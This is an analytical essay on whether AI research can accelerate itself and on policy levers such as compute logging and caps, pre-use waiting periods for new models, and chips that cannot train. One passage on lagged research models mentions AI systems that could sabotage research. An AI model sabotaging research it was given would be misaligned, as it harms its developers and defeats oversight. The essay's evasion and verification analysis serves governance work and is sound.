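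Tom Davidson gives several reasons to distrust these figures in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands. They also usually measure effects within a year or so, but over longer periods companies find ways to work with whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

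The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest the quality of research labour could matter a lot.

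Davidson also replies that the number of experiments isn't fixed, because when a method becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Sceptics answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and these get larger as models do. Davidson responds that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet methods have kept improving.

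This is a good argument that researchers can make some progress without near-frontier experiments. It is less convincing as a forecast for a period of fixed hardware, because some methods save more compute as models grow, and training runs were growing throughout that decade. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts this point. It says that if methods improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, that could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

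Davidson gives most weight to a different reply, that researchers need only one way to improve AI without expensive experiments. They might extrapolate from small tests, design better ones, or improve the software that lets a model use tools. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* likewise attributes many gains after pretraining to clever researchers thinking up tricks. But researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests and failed runs took most of the chip-hours in Olmo 3's post-training.

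Davidson's best guess is that r is between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 and a ceiling of at least 32. In that range, a shortage of compute would hardly matter at first but could matter a lot later. He very tentatively gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI researchers could increase effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At the standard estimate of 3x a year from better methods, the same gain would take more than ten years.

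#### The case for running experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are more doubtful, even if s is exactly 1. They estimate the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research inputs double. If AI supplies the labour, returns above 1 make progress accelerate. They estimate returns of about 0.96 for OpenAI, but also that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. If compute is fixed, only the other third of the inputs can grow, which cuts the returns to about 0.3. Their estimates from counts of published papers start above 1 but fall below it after the same adjustment. Davidson, by contrast, thinks the returns would be comfortably high enough for progress to accelerate when s is 1.

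Ho and Whitfill don't think existing data can answer this question. Figures from AI companies leave out academic research that the companies use, and counts of papers miss ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. The economic model was also designed for economies growing by a few percent a year, not for a research workforce that grows a thousandfold. Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

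*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests cheaper ways to test this. A company could use AI agents in place of the human researchers, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone barely helped but doubling both doubled progress, compute would be the constraint. Only companies with a lot of compute could properly test whether a discovery works at full scale, since that takes a frontier-sized training run.

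### Where research compute goes

As with Olmo 3, most research compute at the large companies goes to experiments and data rather than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

A limit on the size of training runs would therefore not restrict most research compute, and might free some of it for experiments. To reduce K in the formula, a government would have to limit research compute as a whole, as Larsen and Dean propose. It would also have to count the chips that run AI researchers. Otherwise, a company could move experimental work to agents wherever they were good substitutes.

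The share of compute that runs AI researchers seems to be growing quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.1% to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much any company spends on running models for research, although this is one of the numbers they most need for their model.

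### Data as a second limit

Even with enough compute, AI researchers might lack the data to train better successors. Forethought argues that this would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it.

A shortage in the quantity of data seems the easiest kind to deal with. A better method may need less data to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

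Improving the quality of data is harder. Developers have done it largely by drawing on what people already know. They filter out bad text, pay specialists to demonstrate their work, and have models rebuild software that people wrote. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training data. Once AI is better than the best people at a task, people can't supply better examples, so AI has to produce them itself. It could work on a problem for much longer than usual and train its successor on the result, or set itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

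AI researchers would also have much less data about their own inventions than about existing methods. Today's models learned how Transformers work from millions of articles, tutorials and code files. If AI researchers replaced the Transformer with something better, no such material would exist for the new design, so they might be worse at improving it than they had been at improving the Transformer. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". The AI researchers could write many examples of the new design in use, but this would take time and could leave them short of compute.

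Forethought expects these problems to make each improvement harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the total time.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same. If the first step took 1.5 times as long, the second three times and the third six times, each would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect the handicap to stay fairly constant, but this is largely a judgement because nobody has yet observed AI research far beyond human methods.

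#### Reed's doubts

Tom Reed thinks that data would cause a much longer delay. In his view, AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, including choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. According to Transformer, he uses the chipmaker TSMC to show how slowly developers could collect such unwritten know-how. Even if every employee wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he expects developers would need months of recordings just to begin. He expects the first attempt to train on them would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks many such delays could add several years. He also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing entirely new approaches, which Forethought relies on to reduce the need for data.

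Forethought and Reed disagree less about the period before AI can do research on its own. Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay AI reaching that point, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little that demonstrates good research judgement. Reed's chipmaking example matters less for an intelligence explosion that uses only existing chips, but his doubts about judgement and new approaches apply directly.

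#### Experts in other fields

AI that is superhuman at AI research wouldn't automatically know how to do other jobs. If it developed the general learning method that Davidson expects, it could learn them from no more examples than a person needs.

Developers would still need data from each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Controls on specialist data might then delay developers by only months, less than they could today. Employers could prolong the delay by refusing to share records that may give them an advantage over their competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could persuade them by paying enough or promising not to use the data for anyone else, but acknowledges that some would still refuse.

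### How much research AI does now

AI systems have improved quickly at repeating research that people have already done. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later.

AI has had mixed results on new research problems. Cunningham and colleagues note that in recent system cards (the reports companies publish on new models), AI generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. They also cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI research ideas earned high ratings compared with people's, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in AI's research judgement and execution.

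Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

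This is a very large change in six months, but it is hard to tell how much it sped up research. Anthropic rated its own work, using its own models to assess internal records such as Slack messages. Even if the 26% had taken no time while the rest took as long as before, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code had become the constraint at Anthropic.

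Anthropic's own account of its pace is less dramatic than the index. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, the company reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. AI can evidently take over many research tasks before research as a whole goes twice as fast.

Staff estimates of their own productivity gains vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers, and about four times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of an Anthropic risk report, warns that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also says Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of it.

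### Is the loop sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much AI would have to help researchers before progress accelerated without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which multiplying effective compute by 3 adds about 7 points:

6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1

This estimate assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year while research inputs also triple, so the returns to research are 1. For the loop to sustain itself, the 7-point gain on the index must then make research three times as productive, so that the next round is as large as the last. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1 / 6.5, or 15%.

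Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain in research productivity at 9% per point, based on what engineers have reported since coding agents arrived. At that rate, 7 points would make research only about 1.9 times as productive. The resulting gain in efficiency would add about 4 points, which would make research only 1.5 times as productive in the next round, and the effect would fade. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but they think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

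The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the calculation, so the calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for showing that the loop is safely below the threshold. If methods improved 10x a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research inputs still tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1. The required gain would fall to about 7%, so today's 9% would already be enough. If research inputs have been growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's use of coding models suggests, the required gain would be higher than 15%. Faster AI labour could also run short of experiments, which would lower the gain from each new point.

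*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The ratio works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, in which cases multiply if each patient infects more than one other person. The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether a company's loop has become self-sustaining. That could happen before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic with a reproduction number above 1 may produce few cases at first. Progress could also be very fast without a self-sustaining loop if companies kept buying more chips.

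Regulators would therefore need to know what companies put into research as well as how capable their models are. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures including the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as chips, instead of staff. That share should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for experiments. Separate figures for running AI researchers and for running experiments would distinguish the two cases. A cap on total research compute would also make the loop easier to detect, because any acceleration under the cap would have to come from better methods, data or researchers.

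## What outsiders can observe and the rules built on it

A limit on research compute works only if someone outside the company can check how much the company uses. Outsiders can count chips fairly well, but they know much less about what the chips are used for, and even less about data and expertise. Existing laws mostly rely on figures that a developer can calculate and report itself, such as training compute and revenue. Three proposals from late 2026 would need either a company's internal records or a different kind of chip.

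### Who can see each input

Making and buying AI chips both leave records. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories produce almost all high-end AI chips, so governments could track new ones from the start. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian says that a business that spends $10 million on computers will almost certainly tell the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose large tax savings. Purchases of smuggled chips may leave no such record.

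Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips in a building. H100s in a cluster draw about 1.25 kilowatts each before cooling, so a site that draws 125 megawatts could hold about 100,000 of them. Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so someone who doesn't know which chips are inside could easily misjudge the site's computing capacity by a factor of two. Barnett suggests combining power data with satellite images and supply-chain records to check places that governments won't open to inspectors, such as military bases.

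It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between machines as things inspectors could measure. But the chips don't keep records inspectors can trust. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the H100 has no sealed log, and whoever runs the machine can alter its counters. The manufacturer also can't see how buyers use its chips.

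Cloud companies know somewhat more, because they rent out the machines. Ansari describes proposals that they verify customers' identities and keep records, as banks do. These checks are fairly practical for training, where a few large customers book many chips for weeks, but much harder for inference, where software sends huge numbers of small requests. The largest developers also run many of their own chips, so outsiders need the company's logs or people inside it.

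AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies. The inspectors could read messages, code, work logs and compute records, but not change anything. This would let them check compliance with specific rules, such as a limit on post-training. They would also see almost all of the companies' trade secrets, which is a lot to ask of companies whose rivals are in the inspectors' home countries.

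Outsiders learn about training data mainly from what developers choose or have to disclose. A vendor of RL environments knows what it sold to a developer, but the contract is usually private. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for the summary includes the main web domains they collected data from. California also requires a general description of training datasets. A reader could learn from these disclosures that a developer had used medical websites, but probably not how well it had filtered out dangerous passages or how many virologists had written tasks for it.

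Outsiders can observe expertise when a company advertises jobs or well-known researchers change employer. Barnett adds that so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed. He suggests regularly interviewing researchers to check what they are working on. Companies don't recruit AI agents, however, so outsiders know roughly how many Anthropic uses only because the company has released the figure. Once agents do most of the research, outsiders will be able to learn more about a company's expertise from its compute logs than from its payroll.

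### What the legal thresholds count

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will do so. It can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

President Biden's rescinded executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered data centres able to perform 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 100,000 H100s. California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI, and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 puts heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

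The total depends on what a law includes. The EU counts work meant to improve the model before its release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and making synthetic data. The earlier example, a model with 100 billion active parameters, took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, just below the EU's line. If a model of the same size had also generated 10 trillion tokens of the training data, at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just above the line. California's definition mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, RL and other material changes to a model, but not synthetic data.

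These details hardly matter for the largest models. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. At the speed in the worked example, that is about 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds all of these thresholds. The details matter to smaller developers close to a threshold, who may have to hire lawyers to find out whether the law applies to them.

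Abandoned runs and small experiments generally don't count toward the thresholds, though they use most of the compute at some developers. Ansari notes that none of the thresholds covers inference after release either, so a model that reasons for a long time could do far more than one would expect from its training compute. The California report's proposal to use compute only as a first filter addresses part of this problem, provided the later tests let the model reason for as long as a customer could.

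A revenue test, like those in California and Illinois, is easy to apply because accountants already check revenue. It also spares university laboratories and small companies from rules they can't afford. But a company could spend billions of investors' dollars on a dangerous model before it sells anything. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would partly address this by using AI spending as a criterion alongside revenue. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the Act's full licensing scheme would apply only to developers with very large amounts of both.

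### Logging and capping a company's compute

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed a four-step plan for AI companies to account for all their compute, including the experiments that legal thresholds leave out.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research, it also records the code, the datasets and any AI agent that started the job. For inference, it records the model and the number of tokens, and keeps the text unless it has promised the customer not to.
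2. **Classification.** People and AI systems sort the jobs by purpose, after converting the hours on different chips to a common unit. Anything that improves capability counts as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. This includes generating data and running AI agents that help with such research.
3. **Disclosure.** Every two weeks, the company publishes how it divided its compute and how large the error might be. It also describes a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that it had classified as something other than capability research. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be in the sample.
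4. **Verification.** An independent auditor checks the figures.

In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and another 2% for customer answers that it later trains on. Serving customers takes 19%, and safety filters, other research and idle chips account for the rest. A 15% cap on capability compute would force the company to cut it from 66% to 15%, a factor of 4.4.

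The random sample of 30 projects is good for catching large mistakes. If 10% of the compute in the other categories really went to capability research, the sample would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one capability project. If 2% did, the chance would be only 45%, though it would rise with each new sample. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises capability research when they see it.

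#### Where the year of delay comes from

Larsen and Dean estimate a one-year delay to an intelligence explosion. The formula used for the chip gap with China suggests a shorter delay. It counts 3.25 months for each halving of compute, so a 4.4-fold cut would set a company back about seven months.

The year is an estimate for a different event, though. It depends on judgements about how much AI will speed up research and how well AI researchers could make up for missing experiments. The evidence on both is poor. A LessWrong model of a tenfold cut in compute treats AI progress as one training run that never restarts. The model probably understates the delay, because developers sometimes have to start over, which sets them back more when compute is short.

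A percentage cap also allows more compute as the company grows. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of it would match the original 66% in a little over two years. That is acceptable for a stopgap, which is how Larsen and Dean see the cap, but a longer slowdown would need a falling percentage or a fixed amount. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute to slow the discovery of better methods.

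#### How the cap meets the four conditions

The proposal does well on need because its cap covers both experiments and the chips that run AI researchers, so a company can't escape it by moving work from one to the other. It also does well on restriction because a company can reassign its chips within days. Better methods gradually weaken the cap, as they weaken any limit on compute, but capping experiments also slows the search for those methods.

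The main weakness is that the auditor has to see what each job was for. Larsen and Dean admit that capability research is hard to define precisely and that their basic method isn't robust enough under pressure. With extra checks, they think the error could stay at about 6% even if the company tried to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company that reported using the 15% limit could be using 21%, or 1.4 times the limit. The cap would still cut the example company's capability research by more than two-thirds.

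Their broad definition makes cheating harder but also penalises some useful safety work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and capability, so it would have to compete for the same 15%. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Larsen and Dean co-wrote, suggests another approach. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving only 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. Auditors wouldn't have to separate safety from capability, because a company has little reason to pass off capability research as safety research if it must then publish it. But if a company did publish something that improved capability, everyone could use it.

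#### Cost, competition and power

The cost to companies may be lower than it looks, because chips that aren't doing research can earn money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), Joel Brookhart of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis expects that even a pause in developing new models wouldn't slow the industry's growth much, since companies would keep serving customers with existing models. But Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6% after AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026.

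Some people suspect that the leading companies want rules in order to keep competitors out. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like. A percentage cap gives this suspicion some support. Under a 15% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 15,000 for capability research, while a rival with 10,000 could use only 1,500. A fixed cap of 15,000 chips would let the rival use all its chips for research and begin to catch up. Applying the percentage cap only to companies at the frontier would also help smaller rivals catch up.

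Officials could also abuse the power to decide what counts as acceptable research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore say that preparations for pacing should avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Critics of the FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency power to shut systems down, already worry that a regulator could change the Act's thresholds to cover developers of open models. Officials have less discretion under a rule based on published percentages than under one based on a judgement about risk. Lifland and colleagues prefer a limit on the total risk each company may create, but they admit that it would be less robust to a malicious or incompetent government.

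### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the process by which AI improves AI, but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

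Anthropic is trying out a small version of the speed limit. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Evaluators could use that time to look for problems in the model before it influences its successor. A law could set a longer wait, such as 60 to 90 days.

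The effect depends on how much the new model helps. If it would make research 1.3 times as fast as the old one, the company does work during a 14-day wait that would otherwise have taken 10.8 days, so it loses 3.2 days. In general:

time lost = wait × (1 − 1 / speed-up)

| Wait | Lost if the new model makes research 1.3x as fast | Lost if it makes research 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 11 days |
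| 60 days | 14 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 21 days | 72 days |

Developers therefore lose little by following the rule while new models help only a little, but they lose much more if AI research starts to accelerate sharply. The rule also limits how often the loop can repeat. A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year to each help build the next, however fast the research became. The 14-day wait in Anthropic's trial would allow up to 26, so it would do little to slow a real intelligence explosion.

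This rule restricts AI expertise instead of compute, which helps with duration because better methods don't shorten the 90 days. It is less clear that the rule meets the condition of need, because the company can keep using its previous model. If that model already does most of the research, holding back a slightly better one won't make much difference. Lifland and colleagues would let companies do research only with models that finished training at least a set number of months earlier, and they suggest nine. That would widen the gap in ability between the models doing the research and the newest ones, and delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage the research.

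Outsiders would need to know when training ended and which model each agent used, and only the company's logs contain that information. The kind of log Larsen and Dean propose would cover most of it. A law would also have to define the end of training, since developers often keep improving a model while they use it. Embedded evaluators could help, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. But Zvi says the companies haven't given evaluators the same full access as employees, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

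#### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz.

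Delaying the training run is a real sacrifice for one company to make alone. But its researchers can keep testing new methods while they wait, and could win back some of the lost time once the run starts. Outsiders also have to take the company's word for what the schedule would have been. If the company had disclosed how it used its compute, they could at least have seen whether the share going to capability research fell during the delay.

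Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers such steps useful but far too small. He thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, and that the United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as the American lead allowed. Amodei wants an agreement with China, but The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* notes that he expects a speed limit on self-improving AI to be harder to negotiate than a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons.

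### Chips that can't train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years on training new frontier models. Governments would eventually replace companies' chips with ones that can run AI models but can't practically train them, instead of watching how companies use the chips they have.

The plan starts with an agreement between the United States and China, each of which wants to pause if it can confirm that the other has. They would find and register nearly all existing AI chips, and inspectors would check that nobody was using them for large training runs. Factories would switch from making chips that can train models to making inference-only chips. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones. Scientists might still use some of the old chips at internationally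 supervised sites for openly declared research.

Such a chip is possible because training, unlike inference, works backwards through the network and rewrites its weights. A manufacturer can leave out or restrict the operations this requires, or build the weights of an approved model permanently into the circuits. According to an article in Mint by three of the researchers, chips like this already exist, but they don't appeal much to buyers because frontier models go out of date quickly. A pause would keep the models current for longer and make the chips a better investment.

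Of the three plans, this one has the strongest case on visibility and restriction. ASML is the only possible supplier of certain lithography machines. Each takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to transport, and ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for mirrors. A cheat trying to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while pretending they were being used for something else. Fithian also says that China has less AI hardware in total than OpenAI, so a secret Chinese programme on that scale would need most of the country's chips.

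The chips aren't ready yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers could probably adapt some current inference chips for training without much effort. It estimates that suitable designs would take one to four years and rates their feasibility as medium. Until then, the pause would depend on inspecting ordinary chips, and Fithian acknowledges that the tools for this are still in development. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that rival states can't rule out cheating by checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of compute used for training.

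#### Could it last ten years?

Better methods are the biggest threat to the ten-year goal. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling 3x a year, it would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, and a model like Astra, which took 100,000 chips to train, would take two. That rate probably wouldn't continue if developers couldn't keep increasing their compute. Forethought estimates a rate of 1.9x a year for a world in which training compute had never grown large. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 610-fold in ten years, and Astra would take about 160 chips. Those chips would use roughly 200 kilowatts before cooling, too little for anyone to find them from the electricity supply alone.

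The three researchers in Mint accept that the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Phasing out the old chips would help, because a cheat would eventually have few left to use. Barnett thinks that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on some AI research as well. Such limits would be much more intrusive than a ban on making certain chips, and harder to enforce. *Is a pause enforceable* asks whether every policy has a breakdown point, a size of training run below which nobody can enforce it. A hardwired pause seems to have one, and better methods would allow increasingly dangerous models to be trained below it.

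The plan would also give a lot of power to the companies whose models governments had approved, and the three researchers warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Governments would gain considerable influence over what people could use AI for if chips ran only approved models. Supporters can reply that customers would keep today's models for ten years, which is a much smaller sacrifice than switching off the data centres. But Wesley Holliday, another of the researchers, tells Nautilus that political willingness may be the hardest part, and neither government has agreed to slow its own companies.

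### How visibility could get worse

All these rules depend on conditions that may not last. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The reversible ones include a loss of trust in chip monitoring and states refusing inspections. The nearly irreversible ones include better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody can make researchers forget a method or prove that every copy of a model is gone.

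Chips are still concentrated in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Even if inspectors could find 95% of the world's chips, the missing 5% might be enough for a large training run. Barnett would slow this spread by having small buyers rent chips from cloud companies instead of owning them, and by requiring new chips to report their location in order to work. Renting would make chips easier to track, but it would also make small companies more dependent on a few cloud providers, some of which also sell AI models.

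A developer could also make training harder to detect by spreading it over many small sites. A finished model is much harder to monitor than a training run. Barnett notes that a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To contain a model after training, a government would have to monitor thousands of small clusters instead of a few large ones.

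Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. This argument could justify almost any restriction, since it turns a lack of evidence into a reason to act. It is much more convincing for cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as a register of large chip purchases, protection for whistleblowers and research on monitoring. None of these would slow development by itself. For inspections between rival states, he points to the START nuclear treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive checks despite deep distrust. Those treaties dealt with missiles and warheads, though, and the number of parts needed to build a missile doesn't fall every year as the compute needed for a given AI capability does.

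| Rule | Input | Who can observe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Training compute | The developer, which notifies the Commission | Better methods bring capable models below the line |
| California and New York lines at 10^26 FLOP | Training compute, with a revenue test for heavier duties | The developer, and accountants for revenue | Leaves out experiments and reasoning after release |
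| Summaries of training data | Data | Anyone, in general terms | Too vague to check filtering or specialist tasks |
| Larsen and Dean's disclosure and 15% cap | All of a company's compute | An auditor with access to company logs | Capability research is hard to separate from other work |
| Amodei's speed limit, with 14 days on trial at Anthropic | AI research labour | Embedded evaluators, if they can see the logs | The previous model may be almost as useful |
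| Hardwired pause | Chips that can train | Chipmakers, tax authorities and inspectors | Needs American and Chinese agreement, and better methods shorten it |
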